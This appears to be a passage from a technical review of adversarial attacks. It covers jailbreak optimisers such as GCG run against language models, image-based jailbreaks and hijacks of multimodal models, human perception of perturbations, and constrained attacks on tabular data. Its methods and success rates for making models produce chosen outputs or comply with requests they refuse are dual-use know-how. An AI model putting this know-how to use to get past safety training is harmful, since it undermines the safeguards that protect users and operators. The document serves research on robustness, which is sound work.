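The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas. Version 82 builds on ADC, an earlier relaxation method that gradually concentrates the weights on single tokens. It adds a mild form of LSGM and a change to the loss that lets the attack run several attempts in parallel without adjusting the step size. When the agents started with only GCG and internet access, their best loss on Qwen was 2.12, worse than the best tuned method.

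Agents running on another model, GPT-5.5, reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets by copying the target into the starting text, which was possible because the 10 target tokens fit within the attacker's 15. The main comparison excludes this result because it came from a better starting point, not a better optimiser.

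## Are images easier to attack than text?

With full access to the model, images are usually easier to attack than text, although the gap is smaller than it looked in 2023. There are three possible explanations. Adversarial text may be so rare that no short text achieves the attacker's goal. It may exist but be hard to find, because the attacker can't follow a gradient from one token to the next. Or each token may give the attacker too little freedom, since choosing one of 50,000 tokens allows far fewer options than setting thousands of numbers. The evidence best supports the second explanation. The third matters mainly when the attacker wants a long, exact output.

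### Solutions that the attacks missed

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether two text optimisers of the time, ARCA (a substitution method) and GBDA (a relaxation method), could make language models produce toxic words. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to a harmless conversation, and each target output was one to three tokens long. The table shows the success rates when the added tokens came before or after the user's question.

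| Victim model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (not a chatbot) | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA (no safety training) | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna (trained to avoid toxic output) | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna might have been robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to break it. To test the attacks, the group built cases that they knew had a solution. They looked for phrases that GPT-2 almost always continues in the same way. For example, the next token after "Barack" is nearly always "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model will probably close the bracket instead. The attacks had to find preceding text that produced the rare token.

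Carlini and colleagues set the rarity at one in a million and confirmed by brute force that each case had a solution. The attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the case. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA still solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and so 2.5 billion possible pairs. If one in a million works, that makes about 2,500 solutions, and a million random guesses would find at least one 63% of the time. The optimisers therefore failed because they searched badly, at least on GPT-2. The test doesn't prove that the attacks on Vicuna could have produced toxic outputs.

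The group then attacked models that accept images as well as text. These models convert an image into vectors and feed them to a language model alongside the text embeddings. The attack started from random noise and ran projected gradient descent on the pixels for up to 500 steps, with no effective limit on perturbation size. It always produced the chosen toxic output on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. The average L2 length of the perturbation was 0.86 on LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 on the others. These lengths differ by a factor of about three to five, although the paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable.

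Both LLaVA and Mini GPT-4 use Vicuna as their language model. The image attack therefore showed that some input vectors make Vicuna-based models produce toxic text, which the text attacks had almost never done. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser would also succeed, and GCG did so on Vicuna the next month.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) estimates that GCG still took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks. One GCG run took 513,000 model evaluations, whereas one to five gradient computations can be enough to attack an image classifier. But that run was a search for a single suffix that would work on two language models and many requests, which is harder than changing a classifier's label for one image.

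### How much adversarial text exists?

Attackers seem to have plenty of room to control a language model's output through text when the target is short. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) took the 75 tokens that a model considered most likely to come next after a passage from Wikipedia, and searched for 10 extra tokens that would make each of them the model's top choice. The search succeeded more than 85% of the time on each model tested, including Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. These targets were already fairly likely, so the result is weaker evidence about unusual ones.

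When the target answer is longer than the adversarial suffix, suffixes can produce only a small fraction of the possible answers. If a model always picks its most likely next token, each 20-token suffix added to a given prompt leads to exactly one answer. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^{20}$ suffixes but $V^{30}$ possible 30-token answers, so at most one answer in $V^{10}$ is reachable. *GenCtrl* (2026) calls this kind of limit a "discrete bottleneck".

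An attacker who controls the embeddings directly doesn't face this bottleneck. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a transformer, the design behind most language models, can almost always produce any output from some input embeddings, but the proof doesn't cover inputs made of real tokens. Zou and colleagues found attacks on embeddings "relatively trivial" to construct, but the resulting vectors usually match no tokens. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) measured this mismatch for an attack that makes a model keep generating text until it reaches a length limit. Rounding the attack's embeddings to the nearest tokens often moved them too far for the attack to work.

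Solutions also become rarer when the text has to read naturally. Jain and colleagues added that requirement to GCG's objective, and as they increased its weight, the success rate soon fell below the rate without an attack. They expected an image optimiser to handle two goals at once easily. Their result doesn't show whether few natural texts would have worked or GCG failed to find the ones that would.

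### Counting the attacker's bits

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tried to measure the attacker's freedom. He let the attacker change a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that it computes from its input. In the main experiments, these were the vectors that come straight out of the embedding layer. The attacker controlled the vectors for $a$ tokens and tried to make the model produce $t$ random tokens exactly. Fort ran 300 steps of gradient descent per attack and recorded the target length at which half the attacks succeeded, $t_{\max}$. This length grew in proportion to the number of vectors:

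$$t_{\max}=\kappa a$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that the attacker can dictate for each input token whose activations they control. Its value follows from counting bits, if we assume that it takes a fixed number of input bits, $\chi$, to control one output bit. Each vector contains $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, so the attacker controls $adp$ bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits, so the output contains $t_{\max}\log_2 V$ bits. Therefore

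$$adp=\chi\,t_{\max}\log_2 V\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \kappa=\frac{t_{\max}}{a}=\frac{dp}{\chi\log_2 V}$$

Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, has $d=512$ and uses 16-bit numbers. Each vector therefore holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, while choosing one of the model's 50,304 tokens takes about 15.6 bits. (The paper gives the number of possible vectors as $2^{2048}$, which should be $2^{8192}$.) Fort measured $\kappa$ at 24.2, so $\chi=8192/(24.2\times15.6)\approx21.7$.

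| Model | Parameters | $d$ | Output tokens per vector ($\kappa$) | Input bits per output bit ($\chi$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

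Fort's summary gives a range of about 16 to 25 bits, which fits the Pythia models.

He also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens. The search went through the positions in order, tried every token in the vocabulary at each, and kept the best. It had to replace about 12 tokens to force one output token and 33 to force four, or roughly 8 per output token overall. Attacking the activations instead required changing only about 1/24 of one token's activation vector per output token.

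Activations were therefore about 200 times as powerful as tokens. If $\chi$ is the same for both, counting bits predicts a ratio of about 525 (8,192 / 15.6). Fort considers 200 a close match to 525 for such a simple theory, and concludes that turning text into tokens protects models by greatly reducing the attacker's choices.

### Problems with the bits argument

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiments measure only the ratio $p/\chi$. Fort acknowledges that a model probably doesn't use all 16 bits of each number. If it effectively used six, $\chi$ for activations would fall from 21.7 to 8.1, close to the 8.3 he found for tokens. Since nobody knows the effective precision, the theory can fit a wide range of results.

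$\chi$ also varies across models. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same size and vector length, but their $\chi$ values differ by almost a factor of two. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B, yet each of its vectors controls fewer output tokens.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, ran a similar experiment on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were studying text compression rather than attacks, and optimised a single input vector until the model reproduced a given text with at least 99% of its tokens correct. On Pythia-1.4B, one vector could store 139 tokens of random words, close to Fort's 128. One vector could store 316 tokens on Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have the same length as Pythia's, and 792 on Llama-3.1-8B. Fort's formula gives a $\chi$ of about 15 for Pythia but 5 or 6 for the two Llama models. Capacity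 again grew almost linearly with the number of vectors.

The type of text also mattered. One vector could make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book, twice as many as with random words. The limit depended on how probable the text was under the model, whereas the formula counts the full $\log_2 V$ bits for every token. It should therefore be easier to make a model output a plausible sentence than the formula implies.

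Fort's figure of 8 tokens per output token may also depend more on his search method than on the model. The search chose tokens in order and never revised earlier choices. The best attack in *Claudini* used 1.5 tokens per output token and gave each target token a probability of about 76% on average, though it attacked Qwen-2.5-7B, a much larger model.

Image attackers also have less freedom than Fort, who set activations directly and put no limit on the size of the perturbation. They can change activations only through the part of the model that processes images, and they must often keep the perturbation small. The size limit can matter a lot. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) altered images of 224 by 224 pixels to make LLaVA-13B answer any request with one fixed sentence. The attack succeeded 94% of the time with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, but never with a budget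 of 2/255.

At 2/255, each of the 150,528 pixel values can take five levels, which gives the attacker about 350,000 bits to choose. Specifying the target sentence takes perhaps 300. An image that works for every request needs more, but that was also true at 4/255, where the attack worked with only about a third more bits available. The number of available choices therefore doesn't explain why the attack fails at 2/255. It more likely fails because smaller pixel changes can't move the activations far enough.

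### Images and text on the same model

Bailey and colleagues also ran GCG on LLaVA-13B, allowing the attack 32 tokens, which they say is the number an image takes up in that model. The table compares GCG with image attacks on three tasks.

| Task | Image, 8/255 | Image, 4/255 | Text (GCG) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Produce one fixed sentence exactly | 99% | 94% | 13.5% |
| Copy the user's request into a fixed template | 73% | 80% | 0% |
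| Comply with requests it should refuse | 92% | 76% | 82% |

The text attack, GCG, did far worse than the image attacks when the output had to match a target sentence exactly. Most of its failures came close, with the model producing the target sentence followed by extra tokens. When any reasonable attempt to comply counted as success, GCG nearly matched the stronger image attack and beat the weaker one.

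In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images more like text. It converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, a step with no usable gradient. The researchers trained a small network, which they call a shortcut, to approximate this conversion smoothly, then optimised the image using gradients computed through that network.

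With the shortcut in place, image attacks got the model to comply with 57 of 80 requests it should refuse (71.3%), compared with 51 (63.8%) for GCG with 20 text tokens. The group estimated that a successful image took about a third as much computation as a successful GCG suffix. Jain and colleagues described a far larger gap of five or six orders of magnitude.

When the model used its real tokeniser, the image attacks' success rate fell to 47.5% with the better version of the shortcut and to zero with the other. Yet the attacker could influence about 50 times as many tokens as GCG and distort the image without limit. If the attacker's freedom were the main factor, the image attacks should still have outperformed GCG easily. The result fits the search explanation better, because the approximate gradient led the attack to images that worked only with the approximation.

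*Q-MLLM* (2025) attributes the vulnerability of images to the continuous vectors that represent them inside a model, and proposes converting these vectors to discrete codes as a defence. However, discrete codes can also be attacked. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) changed an image's pixels to disturb the features the tokeniser computes just before it picks tokens, which changed the tokens as well. These attacks needed little computation and worked on classification, image search and captioning.

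Comparing image and text attacks that use no optimisation shows how much of the advantage of attacking images comes from the gradient. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) tested models with a misleading statement about a video, either in the text prompt or as writing on the screen. The table shows how often the models chose the wrong answer named in the statement on WorldSense, a multiple-choice test.

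| Model | No attack | Text prompt | Writing on screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.7% | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.6% | 36.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 53.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 46.6% | 41.0% |

Neither type of input was consistently more effective for attacks. On another test, Qwen was more vulnerable to text prompts, while all three Gemini models were more vulnerable to writing on the screen. Images therefore have no general advantage when the attacker only states a falsehood and can't use gradients to adjust the pixels.

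### Image attacks vary widely between models

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey from March 2026, lists several white-box image attacks with reported success rates of 96% to 100%. Such figures are often the best result on a favourable model or task. Zini, Addad and Kapusta found much more variation in success rates when they ran one attack on four models in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (August 2026).

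The targeted attack tried to make a model describe one photograph as if it were another, randomly chosen one. It used 50 gradient steps to bring the vision encoder's output for the first image close to its output for the second. The vision encoder, which turns pixels into vectors, contained only 1.6% to 18% of each model's parameters. The untargeted attack instead pushed the encoder's output away from its original value. Another language model judged whether the descriptions had the intended meaning.

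| Model | Targeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.20 | Untargeted, budget 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

It was easy to make all four models misdescribe an image, but harder to make them give a chosen description. Even the smaller perturbation budget, about 13/255, is three times the one Bailey and colleagues used to make LLaVA output an exact sentence 94% of the time. Bailey and colleagues optimised through the whole model and targeted its output, whereas Zini and colleagues used only the encoder to save computation. On Qwen, an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes, while the encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image.

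Zini and colleagues describe Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks. But their attack may have failed to find perturbations that exist, as the text optimisers did in 2023. Its success rate stayed at about 2% when they quadrupled the budget, although a larger budget should make a targeted attack easier.

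## Does a small norm mean a change people cannot notice?

People can notice a change with a small norm and miss one with a large norm. People who look at a photograph only briefly usually miss perturbations within the standard ImageNet budgets. For text and tabular data, norms are a poor guide to what people notice, so attackers who want to stay hidden need to limit their changes in other ways.

### Two ways a norm can fail

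A norm depends on how much each value changes but not on where the changes are. Suppose one row of an image has brightness (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), which is a white line on a black background. Moving the line one pixel to the right gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). One pixel has fallen by 1 and another has risen by 1, so the L-infinity norm of the change is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 norm is 1.41, even though a viewer sees the same line.

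Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, describe two photographs of 32 by 32 pixels that other researchers had slightly shifted or rotated. The pictures looked much the same as before, but a network classified a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 norm of the change was at least 15.8 and the L-infinity norm was at least 0.87. Both norms are roughly 30 times the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

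The opposite failure occurs when a small change falls where people easily see it. An attacker could move noise from an animal's fur, where it blends in, to a clear sky, where it stands out, without changing any norm. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, found a similar effect with a photograph of a panda. They moved pixel values towards mid-grey, either in a central square of 101 by 101 pixels or across the whole picture. The typical participant noticed the square at a change of 6 levels out of 255, but the whole-picture change only at 9.5 levels. At these thresholds, the L2 norm was 4.1 for the square and 19.3 for the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edges of the square stood out against the black-and-white panda.

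Norms also differ in how well they indicate whether an image still shows the same thing. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example of a handwritten 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.25 can produce a larger L2 norm, 7, but the digit stays easy to read because its white strokes are at 0.75 and the background is at 0.25. L-infinity handles this case better because the 7 and the 9 differ by 0.996 at some pixel, compared with 0.25 for the readable digit. But *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that L-infinity ignores how many pixels change, which also affects what people see.

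### What people notice in altered images

Sharif's group asked 399 people to choose which of ten labels matched an image. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a neural network, and a third saw images altered to fool people as well. For the digits, a team member made the images meant to fool people by hand in a photo editor. For the photographs, the team used gradient attacks and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images. They kept SSIM high when the change was meant to be hard to see and low when it was meant to confuse people.

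The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

| Images and size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Images at the same distance from the original could therefore look almost normal or show something else entirely. However, the perturbations in this test were larger than the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, by a factor of 12 in the L2 norm and about three in the L-infinity norm. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people within smaller limits.

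People can also notice a change long before they stop recognising the object. Sen's group tested this with photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step, and stopped when the picture first looked different. The study used ten kinds of perturbation, including the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Of the 68 people recruited, 42 passed all the attention checks.

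Just-noticeable changes to the same photograph had clearly different norms, so neither the L2 nor the L-infinity norm matched human perception. For the macaw photograph, the median L2 norm was 4.1 for PGD and 17.3 for a shift of the whole picture towards mid-grey. For the cat photograph, the median L-infinity norm was 35 levels for a small rectangle and 12 for a large square.

Sen and colleagues then ruled out every pixel norm at once. If $s$ values each change by $a$, the perturbation's $p$-norm is

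$$\|\delta\|_p=a\,s^{1/p}$$

Under any $p$-norm, people should notice two perturbations with the same $s$ at the same $a$. The researchers changed 288 red values on the cat, either around its eyes or at random places. Participants noticed the change around the eyes at a median of 37 levels and the scattered one at 62. The 3-norm, which lies between L2 and L-infinity, came closest to fitting the results, but people's just-noticeable changes still varied widely when measured with it.

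Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, got results much more favourable to L2. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs, producing 360 altered images. In a laboratory, 18 people compared each altered image with its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The researchers then tested how closely 18 distance and quality measures matched people's ranking of the images. The table shows some of the rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

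| Measure | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Most apparent distortion (MAD), a model of human vision | 0.973 |
| L2 norm | 0.958 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| Number of changed pixels | 0.915 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring visibility, but L2 tied for second place among the 18 measures by rank correlation. It necessarily tied with PSNR, which is the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale when all the images have the same size. Their criticism of L2 rests partly on a different statistic, which depends on the scale. Only L-infinity did badly, perhaps because some of the attacks don't limit the largest change to a pixel.

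The two studies are compatible. Fezza's images all came from gradient attacks and ranged from seemingly untouched to badly damaged, and even a rough measure can rank images that differ so much. Sen's group compared changes that were all barely visible, including artificial squares and dots whose position mattered greatly. L2 may therefore be adequate for comparing weak and strong versions of ordinary attacks, but it can't reliably predict which of two faint changes people will notice.

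Attackers can avoid choosing a measure of perturbation size by having people judge the images during the search. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) does this with an evolutionary algorithm guided by those judgements, but the process would be slow to repeat for thousands of images.

### Learned distances and LPIPS

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares how two images affect the inside of a neural network. The network turns each image into several layers of numbers, called activations. At each position in a layer, LPIPS scales the activations to an L2 length of 1, so that only their relative sizes matter. It also divides each layer by the square root of its number of positions, then joins all the layers into one long vector, $\phi(x)$. The distance between two images is

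$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

Suppose a layer has one position with two activations, (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for another. Scaling each pair to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the distance is 0.28. If the second image instead gave (6, 8), the distance would be zero, because (6, 8) also scales to (0.6, 0.8).

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested LPIPS against about 14,000 judgements from online participants. Each participant saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same. The researchers tested seven attacks at three strengths on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows how often people said "different" for six of the attacks. People also said "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs.

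| Attack and budgets | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L-infinity (2/255, 4/255, 8/255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (2.4, 4.7, 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Small shifts in the positions of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Changes of colour | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual PGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (same LPIPS limits) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

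The usual ImageNet budgets are 4/255 under L-infinity and 3.0 under L2, so people would miss most changes of these sizes in a brief look. They would probably notice more if they studied the two images side by side. Attacks meant to transfer to other models often use 16/255, twice the 8/255 budget at which people noticed 39% of the changes.

When LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier, the average distance for each attack and strength had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. LPIPS matched people's judgements better than L2 did, even with an untrained network.

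Sen and colleagues also tested and rejected a distance based on a neural network. They used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the network their adversarial examples were designed to fool. An attack on a network tends to change that layer far more than it changes how the picture looks. On the macaw, just-noticeable PGD perturbations changed the layer's activations by a median L2 distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for just-noticeable changes to scattered red values. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compared activations from several layers of AlexNet, while the attacks targeted other networks.

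The two groups also set different standards. Sen's group required all just-noticeable changes to be the same distance from the original. Laidlaw's group asked only whether attacks with a greater average distance were more visible. The 0.94 comes from 21 averages rather than individual images, so a distance can pass this test and still be wrong about many pictures. Sen's results are therefore good evidence against using the last layer of the attacked network, but they don't show that LPIPS fails.

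### Using LPIPS as the constraint

Laidlaw's group used LPIPS to build new attacks as well as to measure existing ones. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack turns the limit into a penalty and maximises

$$L(x',y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)$$

where $L$ is the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one. The penalty is zero within the limit. If the attack ends outside it, the next run multiplies $\lambda$ by 10. After five runs, the attack pulls the image back within the limit if necessary.

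Perceptual PGD needs a new formula for the best single step. If $J$ is the matrix that gives the change in $\phi$ for a small change in each pixel, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss, the best step of LPIPS size $\eta$ is

$$\delta=\eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}g}{\|J(J^\top J)^{-1}g\|_2}$$

This reduces to the ordinary L2 step if $J$ is the identity matrix. If two pixels have equal gradients but LPIPS is twice as sensitive to the first, the best step changes the first pixel a quarter as much as the second. Finding the inverse takes too much computation for real images, so the attack approximates it with several extra forward and backward passes per step.

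Training against an attack limited by LPIPS also protected a network against other types of attack. When the attacker could choose from five types, including L2, L-infinity and colour changes, this network classified 32.5% of images correctly. A network trained against L2 attacks got 12.3% right, and one trained against L-infinity attacks got 0.5%.

But an LPIPS limit does not guarantee that people will miss the change. At the same limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the changes made by Perceptual PGD and 27% of those made by the Lagrangian attack. Perceptual PGD may not have used the full 0.5. Still, the paper goes too far in calling the Lagrangian attack imperceptible at this limit, since people noticed its changes more than twice as often as those made by the medium L2 attack.

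### Are L2 attacks harder to see than L-infinity attacks?

L2 attacks often get better image-quality scores, but this can be entirely due to smaller budgets. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR in decibels (dB) is

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{d}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image, and a higher score means a smaller perturbation. On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues used budgets of 0.5 under L2 and 0.03 under L-infinity, and the attacks scored about 40.9 dB and 31.3 dB respectively.

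An L2 norm of 0.5 over 3,072 values gives a PSNR of 40.9 dB, while 31.3 dB corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.5. The L-infinity perturbations therefore had about three times the L2 norm, which accounts for the whole gap of 9.6 dB. For images of the same size, PSNR depends only on the L2 norm of the perturbation, so it cannot measure any other difference between the two kinds.

The judgements collected by Laidlaw's group suggest that L-infinity perturbations may be slightly less visible than L2 perturbations of equal L2 length. If their images were the standard 224 by 224 pixels, each L-infinity budget allowed an L2 length up to 29% greater than the L2 budget of the same strength. The PSNR of the L-infinity attacks would then be up to 2.2 dB lower. Yet at the largest budgets people noticed the L2 attacks more often, 51% of the time against 39%. At the smaller budgets the rates differed by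 only one percentage point.

At similar visibility, the L2 attacks also succeeded more often, 59.0% of the time compared with 44.3% at the medium budgets. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore rank L2 as the strongest of the five existing attack types relative to its visibility. But they tested each attack on a network trained against that same attack, so the difference in success may be partly due to differences between the networks.

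### What people notice in altered text

Norms on token numbers are meaningless because the numbers are only labels. If a vocabulary happens to list "good" as token 4,000, "bad" as 4,001 and "great" as 31,000, then changing "good" to "bad" has a norm of 1 and changing it to "great" has a norm of 27,000. Text attacks that try to stay hidden therefore use other measures:

- An edit count limits how many words or characters may change, but counts "bad" and "great" as equally large changes to "good".
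- A meaning score usually compares vectors that a language model computes for the two texts. It can miss a small change that reverses the meaning.
- A grammar check rejects texts that break known rules.
- A fluency score is the probability of the text under a language model, so it penalises gibberish but can accept a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge texts altered by nine attacks that replace words. The texts were film and business reviews of up to 50 words, and the altered versions had all fooled a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. Participants labelled the texts themselves, said whether they thought a computer had altered them and tried to pick out the altered words. They also compared altered texts with the originals and rated whether the meaning was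 preserved, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

| Texts | Correct label from people | Suspected of alteration | Meaning kept (1–4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |

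People mislabelled 28% of the altered texts. Since they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, the attacks probably account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points. When an attack changes a review so much that people also read it differently, the classifier's new answer may not be a mistake.

BAE and CLARE show that altered text can sound natural without keeping its original meaning. Both use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text, but words with opposite meanings can fit the same gap, as in "the film was ...". People suspected text altered by these two attacks less often than average, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing its original label.

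When participants suspected that a text had changed, they found 45% of the altered words. In a separate test where they knew how many words to look for, they found 52%. Altering more words made texts more suspicious and less clear, but had no measurable effect on whether people chose the right label. Counting edits is therefore a poor way to check whether a text has kept its meaning. People suspected 87% of the altered texts they rated least clear, but only 26% of those they rated clearest.

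The grammar results are less reliable. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people suspected 44.6% of texts with grammar errors and 73.0% of texts without them. But the questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so they may have counted "yes" as reporting an error. That would also explain an odd pattern across attacks. BERTAttack had the fewest reported errors when people saw its texts alone, but the most added errors when they saw the originals too, while CLARE showed the opposite. In the side-by-side test, people said that 40.6% of altered texts contained new errors, but an automatic checker found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

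The study probably overstates how noticeable a typical attack is. The researchers chose texts evenly across different amounts of alteration, up to 40% of the words, so heavily altered texts were overrepresented. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, which gave them an advantage over the other attacks. Participants also knew that some texts were altered, and a reader who isn't looking for changes might miss more of them.

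Many optimised strings are easy to notice. Greedy Coordinate Gradient's objective doesn't require the added tokens to be readable, so the result often looks like gibberish. This doesn't matter to an attacker who types the prompt and is the only person to read it, but it is a problem if the text has to get past an editor or a moderator, or into a document that other people use.

### Rules for tables of data

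For tables of data, such as loan applications or network traffic records, a norm is usually an arbitrary limit on the attacker and doesn't represent human perception. It matters more whether the altered record could be real. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) therefore limits features such as packet rates to values observed for a given class of network traffic.

Features can also depend on each other. Suppose a loan applicant has an income of 50,000, debts of 20,000 and a recorded debt-to-income ratio of 40%. If an attack lowers the debts to 19,500 but leaves the ratio at 40%, the record is inconsistent, because the ratio should now be 39%. A simple check would catch this even though each value looks normal.

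Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, search for the smallest L2 perturbation that fools the classifier and obeys such rules. They use an augmented Lagrangian, the approach that ALMA adapted for image attacks. For one rule, let $h$ be the amount by which the altered record breaks it, with a negative value if there is room to spare. The attack minimises

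$$\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2+\lambda\zeta+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\zeta^2,\qquad \zeta=\max\left(h,\,-\frac{\lambda}{\rho}\right)$$

The $\rho$ term is a penalty that grows quickly with the size of the violation. After each step, the attack replaces the multiplier $\lambda$ with $\lambda+\rho\zeta$, so $\lambda$ grows while the attack keeps violating the constraint. Once the attack satisfies the constraint by a wide enough margin, $\lambda$ falls back to zero and the constraint stops affecting the search.

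In the loan example, let $s$ be the number of percentage points by which the attack lowers the recorded ratio. Consistency requires $s$ to be at least 1, so $h=1-s$. If we ignore the other features and set $\rho=1$ and $\lambda=0$, the best compromise is $s=0.5$. The multiplier then rises to 0.5, and the next values of $s$ are 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1. With a fixed penalty and no multiplier, $s$ would stay at 0.5. Reaching even 0.99 would require $\rho=99$, and very large penalties make the search unstable.

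In practice, the attack takes one gradient step on the perturbation before each update instead of solving for the perturbation exactly. Each rule has its own multiplier and penalty, and so does the requirement to fool the classifier. At regular intervals, the attack raises the penalties for any conditions it hasn't met.

Nishad's group compared this attack, CAPx, with ordinary PGD and with MoEvA2, an evolutionary search that also accounts for the rules. An attack succeeded only if it fooled the classifier and obeyed all the rules. The table shows success rates with an L2 budget of 0.4. In the longer runs, CAPx and MoEvA2 had about twice as many iterations, and MoEvA2 tested ten times as many candidates per iteration.

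| Data | PGD | CAPx | MoEvA2 | CAPx, longer run | MoEvA2, longer run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan applications | 0.0% | 45.2% | 19.4% | 56.6% | 69.4% |
| Network traffic | 2.2% | 83.8% | 63.4% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
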